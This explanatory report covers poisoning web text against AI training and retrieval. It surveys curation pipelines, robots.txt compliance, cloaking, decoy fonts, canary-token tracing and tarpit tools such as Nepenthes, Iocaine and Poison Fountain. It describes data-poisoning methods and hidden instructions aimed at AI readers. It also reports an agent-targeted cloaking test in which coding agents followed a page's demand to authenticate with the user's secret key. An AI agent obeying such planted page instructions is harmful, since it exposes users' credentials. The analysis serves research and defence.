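# Poisoning web text against AI training: false facts for bots, embedded instructions and corrupted names

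## How web text becomes training data, and what it means to poison it

Text poisoning means altering or planting text so that a language model trained on it behaves worse or states something false. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples, most of which developers take from the public web, where anyone can publish. Some website owners who object to developers taking their text now serve false pages to the programs that collect it for AI companies. Propagandists, marketers and security researchers also plant text, for other reasons.

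Fact-flipping replaces a true statement with a fluent false one, usually only in the version of a page that bots receive. Entity corruption changes the names, dates, places or quantities in otherwise accurate text. Prompt injection is text written for a model to follow as an instruction. Some sites generate nonsense in bulk. "Fact-flipping" and "entity corruption" are descriptive labels, not settled technical terms. Both fall under data poisoning, the broader term that the US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses for any attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies part of the training data.

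### One page's path into a model

A crawler, or scraper, is a program that fetches web pages automatically. When it requests a page, such as a local history page that gives the year a bridge opened, it sends a user agent, a name for itself that it can falsify. The crawler may belong to an AI company or to Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages from which many developers build their datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model with openly documented training data, traces most of the model's pretraining corpus to Common Crawl. A site owner who targets only the AI companies' own crawlers therefore does not affect the copy in the archive.

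*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Common Crawl stores a page as the server first sends it, before any scripts run. The archived copy therefore lacks any text that scripts add later. An extraction tool then removes menus and other boilerplate and keeps the text it identifies as the main content.

Developers then filter the extracted text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes one developer's pipeline, which starts from Common Crawl data up to October 2025. It blocks known malicious domains, keeps pages that a classifier confidently labels English or Chinese, discards repetitive text, screens for sensitive content and removes near-duplicates. Two fine-tuned language models then filter the rest for quality. Extraction, filtering and deduplication together make up the curation pipeline. Pipelines for Common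 Crawl differ in their details, but *FLUX* (2026) says their core design is largely the same. They can also remove much of the text. For Olmo 3, simple rules about length, characters and repetition removed 76% of the pool, and the English filter removed a further 2.5%.

None of these steps checks when the bridge opened. Quality classifiers typically learn from proxies for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. Graf and colleagues note that the filters score whole documents and were not designed to detect planted text. *CORTEX* (2026) presents a newer pipeline that does score factual accuracy, and marks two widely used older ones, DCLM and C4, as having no such step. A typical filter can't distinguish a well-written page with the wrong year from one with the right year.

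The text that survives is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a huge quantity of text. If ten other pages give the right year for the bridge, the false year is one example against ten. Post-training then turns the model into a helpful assistant. It usually begins with a much smaller set of example answers and often continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer. The developer chooses this material far more carefully than the web text, and it can weaken tendencies the model learned in pretraining.

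### The second route

A chatbot can also fetch the bridge page while answering a question. This is called retrieval, and it can happen even if the page was never in a training set. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways AI systems reach the web: collecting pages for training, indexing them for search, and fetching a single page at a user's request. The large vendors publish a separate crawler name for each. OpenAI's are GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User; Anthropic's are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User.

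A site owner cannot always tell from a crawler's name in the server log how a page will be used. According to OpenAI's documentation, if a site allows both the training crawler and the search crawler, the company may use the results of one crawl for both purposes. More than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with mixed uses, according to a figure cited in *terms.txt* (2026).

NIST distinguishes the two routes by whether the attacker controls training data or "resources", such as web pages, that a model takes in at runtime. A false page that a chatbot retrieves can affect its answers the day the page is published, without passing through a curation pipeline, and stops doing so once the owner corrects it or search no longer finds it. A falsehood learned in pretraining reaches users only with a new model, and removing it may require retraining from scratch.

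A user who gets the wrong year for the bridge can't see whether the model learned it in training, read it on a page seconds earlier, or made it up. News coverage has also confused training with retrieval. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the article quotes a sentence about "retrieved data" from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

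*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots in April 2025, tried to distinguish between these explanations. It collected 416 answers to prompts based on false claims from the same Russian network, known as Pravda. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 8% of answers, nearly always when the prompt concerned an obscure detail, and the researchers concluded that search had found little else on the topic. A visible link is good evidence of retrieval, but the obscurity of the prompts is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest, because a falsehood learned in training would also be most likely to appear in answers on topics with little accurate text. A cleaner test would ask the same model the same question with web access switched off.

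### Two aims, with or without a trigger

Poisoners have one of two broad aims. The first is what NIST calls an availability breakdown, in which the attacker disrupts other people's timely and consistent use of a system. An attacker might attempt this by filling a corpus with nonsense until the model writes badly. The second is an integrity violation, in which the system keeps working but produces what the attacker wants, such as the wrong year for the bridge.

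Wasting a developer's resources counts only loosely as an attack on availability, because the model's users lose nothing. For example, a tarpit is software that traps a crawler in an endless set of linked, machine-made pages. It uses up the crawler operator's bandwidth and storage even if every page is later discarded.

The distinction between untargeted poisoning and backdoors matters more for reading the evidence. An ordinary false fact is untargeted, so anyone who asks about the bridge may get the wrong year. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. For instance, a model might answer normally but produce gibberish when the phrase appears. NIST observes that a backdoor requires control of both the training data, to poison it, and the later input, to add the trigger. Backdoors are therefore hard to find in testing, and they are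 of limited use to a site owner who wants to make the model generally worse, because ordinary users will never type the phrase.

The two also differ in how much competing text the training data contains. There is almost none for a rare trigger phrase, but a false date has to outweigh the true one. An experiment in which a few hundred documents plant a backdoor is therefore poor evidence that a few hundred documents can change the date a model gives for a well-known event.

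### Who does it, and why

*Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* shows why a site owner might want to poison text. Bailey, the blogger who wrote it, had found that OpenAI's training data included the blog's writing, taken without permission. Bailey gave up on the idea of blocking scrapers because new ones would keep appearing and changing their addresses, and looked instead for a text equivalent of Nightshade, a tool that alters images so that models misread them. Bailey reasoned that if enough people made scraped material unreliable, the models' output would become less accurate and less desirable, and the companies might have to ask permission. Bailey's first attempt was to put a hidden instruction after each post, which Bailey admitted might not work.

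Some opponents of AI would rather damage it than negotiate over consent. The Poison Fountain project, for example, supplies poisoned text that other people's sites can serve to crawlers.

Propagandists want a poisoned model to appear to work normally. The Pravda network is a group of some 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

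Marketers share this interest. "Generative engine optimization" means making a site more visible in AI answers, and Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells measurements of that visibility. Most of this work is ordinary promotion, but it starts to become poisoning when a firm plants disguised or false praise in the hope that models will absorb it. Security researchers study such planting to measure the danger and suggest defences. Graf and colleagues tested something close to it by training models on planted text that favoured one carmaker, aircraft manufacturer or vaccine maker over a rival. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their comments into archived copies of pages instead of posting them.

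### A request, not a lock

Most site owners who object to scraping begin with robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The convention dates from 1994. The formal standard, RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, states that crawlers are "requested to honor" these rules and that the rules are "not a form of access authorization", so the file can't stop a crawler that ignores it.

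In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of how far bots obey robots.txt on a busy university website. They put up four versions of the file for two weeks each: a permissive baseline, a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, a rule confining most bots to one section, and a rule barring most bots from everything. For each bot, they calculated the share of its behaviour that complied with the rule. Under a total ban, for instance, only requests for robots.txt counted as compliant.

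| Crawler | 30-second wait | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, user requests) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average over all categories of bot | 62% | 31% | 26% |

The paper's main result is that bots comply less as the rules get stricter, and the bottom row shows this. Part of the decline is due to how compliance was measured, because many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages without being asked. GPTBot and ClaudeBot don't follow the pattern, since both stayed out when faced with a total ban. Bytespider did not stay out, and 15 of the 47 bots in that part of the experiment never looked at the file. Some apparent violations may also have come from impostors using a respectable crawler's name.

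Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which draws on more than 5,000 websites, puts compliance at 98.5%. Known Agents sells a robots.txt product, and an overall rate depends heavily on how many visits were subject to a rule that forbade anything. The university experiment is a better guide to what happens when a site forbids access, though it covers one site in early 2025 and OpenAI's policy has since changed. In December 2025, OpenAI removed wording that had implied ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Its documentation now warns that the rules "may not apply" to fetches that a user starts. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reported new data showing the bot visiting sites that disallow it.

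Much of the motive for poisoning is that crawlers can ignore robots.txt, which Bailey calls a social contract that the companies deliberately broke. If a site bans crawlers in that file and also serves poisoned text, only the crawlers that ignore the ban will collect the text. A site owner who wants to poison GPTBot therefore probably has to allow it to crawl the site.

Crawlers that obey robots.txt files can miss a larger share of reputable reporting than of misinformation. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. As a result, training data may contain fewer accurate reports to counter a false claim, even if nobody has poisoned it. The size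 of this effect is unknown because the researchers did not examine a training corpus, and developers can still license newspaper archives. News publishers also block crawlers unusually often. Of 569 startup websites whose robots.txt files Mehri and colleagues could read in October 2026, only 18 blocked a training crawler.

### The argument in five premises

Poisoned text can harm a model through training, as protesting site owners hope, only if all of the following are true.

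1. The crawler receives the poisoned version. This is in doubt whenever the owner relies on cloaking, which means serving automated visitors a different page from the one people see, because the server must first recognise a visitor that can lie about its name.
2. The text enters an archive or corpus and survives cleaning.
3. The model learns it in spite of competing true text. Much depends here on the poison rate, the share of training text, usually counted in tokens, that is poisoned.
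4. The effect outlasts post-training.
5. Users notice, or the developer bears a cost.

Since each premise matters only if the earlier ones hold, their probabilities multiply. Graf and colleagues make this explicit for the early links, in the case of an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

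The first factor is the chance that the attacker can place text on a page. The second is the chance that the text then appears in the output of the crawler and extraction tool, and the third is the chance that it passes the filters after that. The first factor is 1 for owners on their own pages, but they have few pages, whereas a commenter can try many. The product of these factors is only the chance that the text gets into the corpus. Finding out whether it changes a model requires a training experiment. In the experiments of Graf and colleagues, the planted preferences showed up clearly after pretraining and then shrank in post-training. Retrieval skips the second, third and fourth premises, so a chatbot repeating a false page from live search is not evidence for them.

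The fifth premise concerns people and money, and it depends on who is doing the poisoning. Bailey's plan works only if customers find the output unreliable, or if a developer spends so much on cleaning data that asking permission looks cheaper. A wrong date that no one catches would give site owners no leverage, though a propagandist would count it as a success.

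## Serving crawlers a page that readers do not see

Poisoning can work only if the crawler receives the poisoned text. Site owners have two ways to deliver it. With cloaking, the server tries to identify bots and sends the false page only to them, which fails when it misidentifies a visitor. The other method is to send everyone the same files, but with false text that crawlers read and most people don't see. For example, the text may sit behind a link nobody clicks, or a font may display different words on screen. This method doesn't require identifying visitors, but a blind visitor's screen reader may read the false text aloud.

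### Recognising a bot

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) lists four kinds of clue that a server has about a visitor: the user agent and other details the visitor declares, the network address it connects from, technical traces of its software (such as whether it runs scripts), and its behaviour over time. Commercial bot-detection services weigh all four. A blogger who writes a few lines of server code will probably check only the user agent.

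The name a visitor sends is the weakest clue that it is an AI crawler, because anyone can send any name. Rijo (2026), in *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses*, reported that scanners had used the names of ClaudeBot and 12 other AI crawlers while looking for files that contain passwords and keys. A site that served false pages to everything called ClaudeBot would have served some of them to these scanners. Network addresses are harder to fake. OpenAI, Anthropic, Common Crawl and others publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a server can check whether a visitor using a crawler's name connects from a listed address. This check catches impostors but misses a crawler that calls itself Chrome and connects from an unlisted address.

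Chen and colleagues measured what sites do with these clues. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 of the most popular websites under 15 names. Before and after each batch, they requested the same page as an ordinary Chrome browser to see how much it changed on its own. When they used the name ChatGPT-User, 21% of sites refused the request and 5% sent an altered page. Sites refused crawlers that collect training data more often, with 26% refusing GPTBot, 28% refusing ClaudeBot and 25% refusing Common Crawl's CCBot. About 4% of sites altered pages for those three, but 3% did so for an invented bot, so the AI names account for only about one percentage point of that.

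Most sites that treat AI crawlers differently block them rather than try to deceive them. When the researchers reviewed the altered pages by hand, they found only four sites with text that was written for AI systems and withheld from browsers. Two served documentation for coding tools, and one served a short introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored copy.

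This doesn't rule out sites serving false facts to crawlers. The reviewers were looking for text that addressed AI systems or advertised to them, and their software ignored sentences that mostly matched the version served to browsers, so they could have missed a single changed date. They also checked the web's most popular sites, which protesting bloggers are unlikely to run.

In the same experiment, when the researchers' simple client on the campus network switched from an AI name to Chrome's, 61% of the refusals disappeared. A site that cloaked in the same way would serve the true page to a crawler posing as Chrome and the poison to one that gave its real name. Running a full browser also removes most of the software clues, leaving only the crawler's address and behaviour to identify it.

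A site owner can't easily check whether a trap works. An owner who visits the site using a crawler's name may see a different page from the one the real crawler gets. Anthropic's real page fetcher, for example, received 77% of the pages that were blocked when researchers imitated it.

### A web that only agents see

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) proposed cloaking as an attack on AI agents, meaning models that browse and take actions for a user. Agents can be easier to recognise than ordinary visitors because many run on the same few automation tools, which leave the same traces in the browser. A malicious site would show people a harmless page and show agents either a copy with hidden instructions or a different page. The user would have no way to notice because they read only the agent's report.

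Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, tried this on an internal programming documentation site. The site showed people the documentation but showed agents a demand to authenticate with a secret key from the user's machine. Zychlinski tested the coding tool Cursor on the page with three 2025 models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the attack succeeded with all three.

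The paper does not give the number of attempts, and the server only had to recognise one tool on a site with no other traffic. The result is good evidence that those models would follow instructions on a cloaked page, but weak evidence that a site could reliably pick out agents among its real visitors. The security company SPLX has since reported that OpenAI's Atlas browser is also vulnerable to cloaking. None of the four sites that Chen and colleagues found was attempting an attack like Zychlinski's.

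In Zychlinski's proposal, the harm comes from an agent that has access to the user's files and obeys a page's instructions while visiting it. This has little to do with training, because a crawler that stored the same page for a training corpus would not be acting for a user and would not carry out the instructions.

### Links that people do not follow

In *Poisoning Well*, Heydon Pickering, who writes about web design, describes a method that doesn't require detecting crawlers. Each of Pickering's articles has a link to a corrupted copy of itself, marked "nofollow" to ask search engines to disregard the link. Pickering is betting that Google's crawler will respect this request, which he calls "a leap of faith", and that crawlers collecting text for AI will ignore it. As a precaution, Pickering also asks search engines not to index the copies and Google's crawler not to visit them.

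A program makes the copies by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random substitutes. In the corrupted copy of *Poisoning Well*, "You can't stop these crawlers" becomes "You can't melt these crawlers", and most sentences are much stranger. The result is nonsense rather than false facts. Every crawler can still read the original article, so the copy adds bad text to a corpus without removing any good text.

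At least one web search index has stored the corrupted copy alongside the true one, so some crawler collected it. Pickering had taken precautions to keep it out of search, but they failed in this case.

The nonsense is an ordinary page at an ordinary address, so a crawler can't avoid it by posing as a browser or rendering the page. A crawler that respects the label never reaches it, so the method mostly affects crawlers that break the rules, as does poisoned text behind a robots.txt ban. Pickering wasn't sure it would have any effect on a model, and dropped the idea of linking the nonsense pages to one another, as a tarpit does, for fear of confusing human visitors.

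Screen-reader users need special care because they move through a page by its links and would hear ones that a sighted reader overlooks. Pickering labels the link as leading to nonsense. *Poisoning Bad AI Actors*, a blog post about similar bait, suggests marking such links so that screen readers and keyboard navigation skip them. But a crawler can also read the mark, and its operator could treat it as a sign of bait.

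Text hidden by styling has the same weakness. Bailey wanted to hide an instruction from sight and from assistive technology without spoiling the page for people who use feed readers or a browser's reading mode. Bailey believed that most scrapers would ignore the styling and collect the text anyway. That is plausible for a crawler that saves only the page's code, but one that renders the page can work out which text a person would see and discard the rest. Chen and colleagues' software used this method to separate visible text from hidden text. Google's search rules also forbid hidden text and hidden links, so the site's owner risks losing search traffic.

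### Fonts that change the words

ShieldFont is a free web font that displays different words from those in the page's code. It drew wide press coverage in July 2026. The Brazilian design studio Seneda & Abrucio made it with the Danish type foundry Playtype, according to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* explains that ShieldFont's software writes decoy words into the code, and the font turns them back into the original words on screen. The font does this with substitution rules, which designers normally use to join pairs of letters neatly.

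According to TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish instead of your content* (2026), the software replaces about a quarter of the words. It draws each substitute from one of roughly 250 pools of similar words, replacing plural nouns with plural nouns and past-tense verbs with past-tense verbs, so the text stays mostly grammatical but often makes no sense. In the code of ShieldFont's *Live demo*, for example, an essay about giving up public writing includes the phrase "why I beefed microwaving that".

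The studio's own tests suggest that ShieldFont is better at withholding text than at poisoning a model. The studio took passages that had passed FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects educational text for a large public training dataset, and ran them through the filter again with the decoy words. Only about one in ten still passed. In a separate measurement, 55.8% of altered passages no longer made their original factual claim, which implies that more than four in ten still did. These results may satisfy a writer who wants to stay out of training data, but they are less encouraging for someone hoping to teach a model falsehoods, because a developer with a similar filter would discard most of the decoys.

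The font works well against a crawler that poses as a browser, because every visitor receives the same code. It even works against a crawler that renders the page but then copies the text from the code. To recover the real words, the crawler has to take a picture of the page and run optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters. This takes more computing than copying code, particularly across billions of pages, but OCR is routine technology.

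Much of the burden falls on blind readers, because a screen reader works from the code and would read the decoys aloud. ShieldFont has a beta feature that supplies the original words in sealed form. To open them, the visitor's computer has to solve a puzzle, which takes about 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer and around 14 on a deliberately slow device. ShieldFont's makers concede that a harder puzzle would achieve nothing, because crawlers would switch to OCR and only the readers who need the feature would wait longer. The demo also offers the feature to people who use translation software or their own fonts.

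Search engines also work largely from the code, so they may index a page under words its author never wrote. Dobler's *ShieldFont* (2026), a review for a German web-design magazine, counts lost search visibility among the font's drawbacks.

Sans AI, a newer tool from the Australian university RMIT, "looks like Courier but becomes nonsense when it's scraped", according to Foley (2026) in *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*. MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, found that it was offered as a browser extension, with no font file. Its options for social media and web pages don't use a font. They swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, store words back to front and insert invisible characters, some of which make the browser display the text in the right order. A screen reader would probably have trouble with the result. The text is also easy to detect, because ordinary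 English contains almost none of these characters, and a developer could remove or convert them automatically.

### Altered charts

Numbers in charts would be a natural target for fact-flipping, since a wrong figure looks much like a right one. The best-known case is hard to assess. *Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane*, written by a user of the Polish link-sharing site Wykop, says that Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that reviews computer hardware, had begun hiding "poisoned" data in its performance charts. Bots supposedly responded with cookie recipes instead of frame rates.

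The post links to a video but doesn't explain how the channel hides the data or name the bots, so this is an unconfirmed second-hand report. If it is accurate, the recipes suggest that a model read the chart while answering, and perhaps followed an instruction in it, because a model that had learned false frame rates in training would give those rather than recipes.

### Tracing invented facts from server to chatbot

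*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a site can deliver particular facts to particular bots. The team, mostly at Duke University, built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten blanks for details such as a hometown, and the server filled them with different values, which the researchers call canary tokens, for every visitor. Alice's hometown might be New York on the page sent to one crawler and Los Angeles on the page sent to another. If a chatbot later answers Los Angeles, the answer probably came from the second crawler's copy.

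The server counted requests with the same user agent and network operator as one visitor, and always showed that visitor the same version. The average site had 592 such visitors. The researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, waited two months, and in March and April 2026 began asking 22 chatbots about each one. They first told the chatbot to search the internet for the details, then asked whether it had found any other versions of the site. Four chatbots, including DeepSeek, returned nothing from the sites, which left 18.

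A chatbot might produce one matching value by luck, so the researchers required at least two from the same visitor's versions. Each value came from a pool of at least 1,000, which makes the chance of guessing two particular values roughly

$$P \approx \frac{1}{10^3} \times \frac{1}{10^3} = 10^{-6}$$

They also discarded matches that involved numbers or ambiguous words. The one-in-a-million figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because it applies to one pair of values from one visitor, and each site had hundreds of visitors with ten values each. Links that turned up only once are therefore less certain, but the main ones appeared in repeated rounds of questions.

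| Visitor that received the text | Chatbots that repeated it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot company's own declared crawler | ChatGPT, Copilot, Duck.ai, ERNIE, Gemini, Granite, Llama, Nova, Perplexity |
| Another company's search crawler | Claude, Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Step-3, Venice, Vibe |
| A visitor with an ordinary browser or app name | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar |

Six chatbots repeated text that the server had sent to what looked like an ordinary browser. Kimi's answers contained text served under eight browser and app names, and the researchers infer that its scraper rotates through a long list of them. A site that cloaked by user agent would have sent all of these scrapers the true page.

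Half of the chatbots repeated text that the server had given to another company's search crawler. The requests in Google's name came from Google's network, and Brave's also appeared genuine, so the chatbots were probably reading search results. To reach Claude this way, a site owner would have to give the false facts to Brave's crawler, and people who use Brave's search engine could then see them too. Doing the same with Google is riskier, because its rules forbid cloaking and a site that breaks them can lose its ranking. If the owner protects that ranking by showing search engines the real page, the chatbots that depend on those search engines will get the real page too.

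The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and used robots.txt files to ban all bots from the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept repeating details from both groups. The researchers report that only Duck.ai stopped in both cases. Crawlers had already collected the pages before the bans, so the result shows that a site can't easily withdraw its text after it has been crawled. It doesn't show that a ban from the first day would fail. Stored copies may help a poisoner by preserving a false fact after its page is gone, but they may also preserve the true version of a page that its owner poisons later.

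Unlike Zychlinski's test, the study follows invented facts through widely used commercial chatbots and identifies which visitor received each one. But the task was easier than a protesting site owner's. The server never had to tell bots from people, because every visitor got an invented version. The people and companies also didn't exist, so no other website contradicted the invented details.

The study provides no evidence about training. Its prompts told the chatbots to search the web, and the sites had been public for only a few months. Duck.ai stopped giving the details when the sites disappeared, which would be surprising if its model had memorised them. None of the matches involved the training crawlers GPTBot or ClaudeBot. Seiden and colleagues think they probably observed retrieval, and suggest running the same method for longer to study training.

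## Crawler traps and poisoning services in use

Misleading crawlers at scale takes more bad text than one person could write, and several free tools now generate it automatically. Poison Fountain is designed to supply bad text, while tarpits such as Nepenthes mainly waste a crawler's time and supply bad text as an extra. Nobody knows how many sites run these tools, but there are few reports of their use. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 465 Reddit threads about nine anti-AI tools, some of which protect images rather than text. Someone claimed to have deployed one of the tools in only 57 of the threads.

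### Nepenthes and its babble

A pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B, released Nepenthes in January 2025 and named it after a carnivorous pitcher plant. A crawler fetches a page, collects its links and fetches those pages in turn. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* explains that every link on a Nepenthes page leads to another Nepenthes page, so a crawler that follows them never finishes. In a description quoted in OSnews' *Nepenthes a dangerous tarpit to trap LLM crawlers*, Aaron B says the program generates pages at random but always returns the same page for the same address, so the maze looks like ordinary stored files. He says it also responds slowly on purpose, which wastes the crawler's time and keeps it from overloading the owner's server.

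The owner can also fill the pages with what Aaron B calls Markov babble. A Markov chain is a procedure that picks each word by looking only at the word, or the few words, just before it. It starts by counting which words follow which in a sample of real writing. Suppose the sample is "The bridge opened in 1932. The library opened in 1951. The bridge closed in 1951." After "the", the next word is "bridge" two times out of three. After "bridge", it is "opened" half the time. "Opened" always leads to "in", which leads to 1932 one time in three and to 1951 two times in three. Starting from "the", the chance of producing the true sentence about the bridge's opening is

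$$P(\text{the bridge opened in 1932}) = \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 1 \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{9}$$

and the chance of producing a false one is

$$P(\text{the bridge opened in 1951}) = \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 1 \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{9}$$

The false sentence is twice as likely because the chain picks the year based only on the word "in". It doesn't record whether the sentence was about a bridge or a library, or an opening or a closing. Each pair of neighbouring words comes from real writing, so short stretches read naturally, but the whole means nothing. With a larger sample, a chain can change topic several times in one sentence. One Nepenthes page that Zhang and colleagues found set the Red Sox, a baseball team, "against the Dutch" and ended the same sentence with "the population of Las Vegas". A chain that uses more of the preceding words to pick the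 next one produces longer sensible stretches, but still drifts off topic.

Babble therefore contains some false statements, but these are accidental and not skewed toward any particular falsehood. It can score better than real writing on simple statistics. On a standard measure of vocabulary diversity, Nepenthes text scored 135 or 187, depending on the sample it imitated, while real web text scored 91.

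Aaron B hopes that the babble will hasten "model collapse", the decline that can occur when developers train models on earlier models' output. This depends on developers training on whatever their crawlers collect. A commenter on atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a January 2026 Hacker News discussion, objected that talk of model collapse "assumes zero agency on the part of the researchers", who can choose better data.

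The evidence that Nepenthes works comes mainly from its developer's server logs. Aaron B told 404 Media that bots had requested the maze's pages millions of times, and that even Google's crawler had failed to avoid it. *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that OpenAI's was the only major crawler to escape. Logs like these can show that crawlers fetch the pages, but not that anyone trains a model on them. The burden on a crawler's operator may also be small, because a large crawler visits many other sites while it waits for a slow one.

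### Iocaine

The programmer Gergely Nagy, interviewed by Open Source Security (2026), modelled Iocaine on Nepenthes but changed how crawlers reach the trap. Crawlers enter Nepenthes by following a link into its maze, whereas Iocaine works with a reverse proxy, a program that handles requests to a website. The proxy sends garbage to visitors that appear to be AI crawlers and the normal site to everyone else. In *iocaine 2.0.0*, Nagy describes Iocaine as "purely about generating garbage" and leaves any slowing of the crawler to the proxy.

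This makes Iocaine a form of cloaking, which fails against a scraper that passes for an ordinary browser. In *iocaine 3.5.1*, Nagy suggests a partial solution for scraping operations that collect addresses with simple programs and fetch them later with full browsers, as some do. If Iocaine recognises the simple program and fills its queue with maze addresses, the browsers will visit those addresses.

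Zhang and colleagues measured how fast such a queue grows. They sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine and into an ordinary site with the same number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request used up one address and revealed 4.37 new ones on average, so after $n$ requests the queue held about

$$(4.37 - 1) \times n$$

addresses. When the researchers stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still waiting. A crawler in this position stops only when it reaches a limit that its operator has set. Setting such a limit for each site is easy, but a low one also cuts off large sites that are genuine.

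Iocaine is better at wasting crawlers' requests than at poisoning models, although Nagy's slogan for it is "the deadliest poison known to AI". Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 pages with it and found titles, metadata, strings of words and links, but no article text. A model has little to learn from such pages, whether true or false.

### A maze of true statements

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers its customers a tarpit that doesn't use false text. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes hidden links that only suspected AI scrapers receive. The links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance on varied topics. To avoid spreading misinformation, Cloudflare made the content "real and related to scientific facts", but irrelevant to the site being scraped.

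Cloudflare gives two reasons for preferring a maze to a block. When a site blocks a scraper, the operator learns that the site has detected the scraper and changes tactics. The maze also helps identify bots, because hardly any person would follow four links through irrelevant pages. Cloudflare adds visitors that follow that many to its list of known bots.

Cloudflare's *What is AI data poisoning?* defines poisoning as a deliberate attempt to bias a model's training data so that its output is skewed. AI Labyrinth does not meet that definition. Cloudflare wants to affect training, since it says the maze leaves crawlers with less useful information for models, but it does this by withholding a site's text, as a block would. A model trained on the maze's pages would mostly learn correct science. It might also learn a few accidental errors, because language models make mistakes and Cloudflare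 describes removing malicious code from the pages but not checking their facts.

Nepenthes is only a trap unless it is set to produce babble. It then becomes an attempt at poisoning, because its developer hopes that training on the babble will make models worse.

### Poison Fountain

Zhang and colleagues date Poison Fountain's release to December 2025, but The Register reported on 11 January 2026 that it had been running for about a week (excerpted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*). Its website cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register that regulation could no longer stop the technology and that "what's left is weapons" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain”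 That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The same source said that members worked for major American AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, also citing The Register, gives their number as five.

A website that uses Poison Fountain forwards a crawler's request to the service, which generates a new document and returns it for the website to pass on. The website's owner doesn't store the document and may never see it. Of 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected in August 2026, 98.0% were unique. In a sample of 50 text documents, 41 resembled technical documentation and seven resembled news. The service also returns code, with a median length of 130 lines, compared with 66 in a large collection of real code.

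Miasma, which Austin Weeks released in March 2026, forwards text from Poison Fountain rather than generating its own. It turns that service into a tarpit by adding links that lead back to Miasma. In an example in *miasma 0.2.7*, each scraper receives about 100,000 pages, or 250 megabytes, before Miasma releases it.

| Tool | Released | How a crawler reaches it | What the crawler receives |
|---|---|---|---|
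| Nepenthes | January 2025 | Follows a link into the maze | Slow pages of links, with optional babble |
| Iocaine | January 2025 | The site's proxy recognises it | Titles, strings of words and links |
| AI Labyrinth | March 2025 | Follows a hidden link | Accurate but irrelevant text |
| Poison Fountain | December 2025 | The site forwards its request | New text or code, often with errors |
| Miasma | March 2026 | Follows a hidden link | Poison Fountain's output and more links |

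The central service lets its developer improve the poison on every website that uses it at once. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any work by the websites. The project also depends heavily on this one person. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author in Poison Fountain's Reddit community.

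Generating new text for every request makes the poison hard to trace. Zhang and colleagues looked for distinctive strings that would identify it elsewhere on the web, but every error they had confirmed by hand appeared only once in the 2,000 documents. The strings that recurred were ordinary, such as software licences and the names of real things. A developer therefore can't remove the poison by searching for known false statements.

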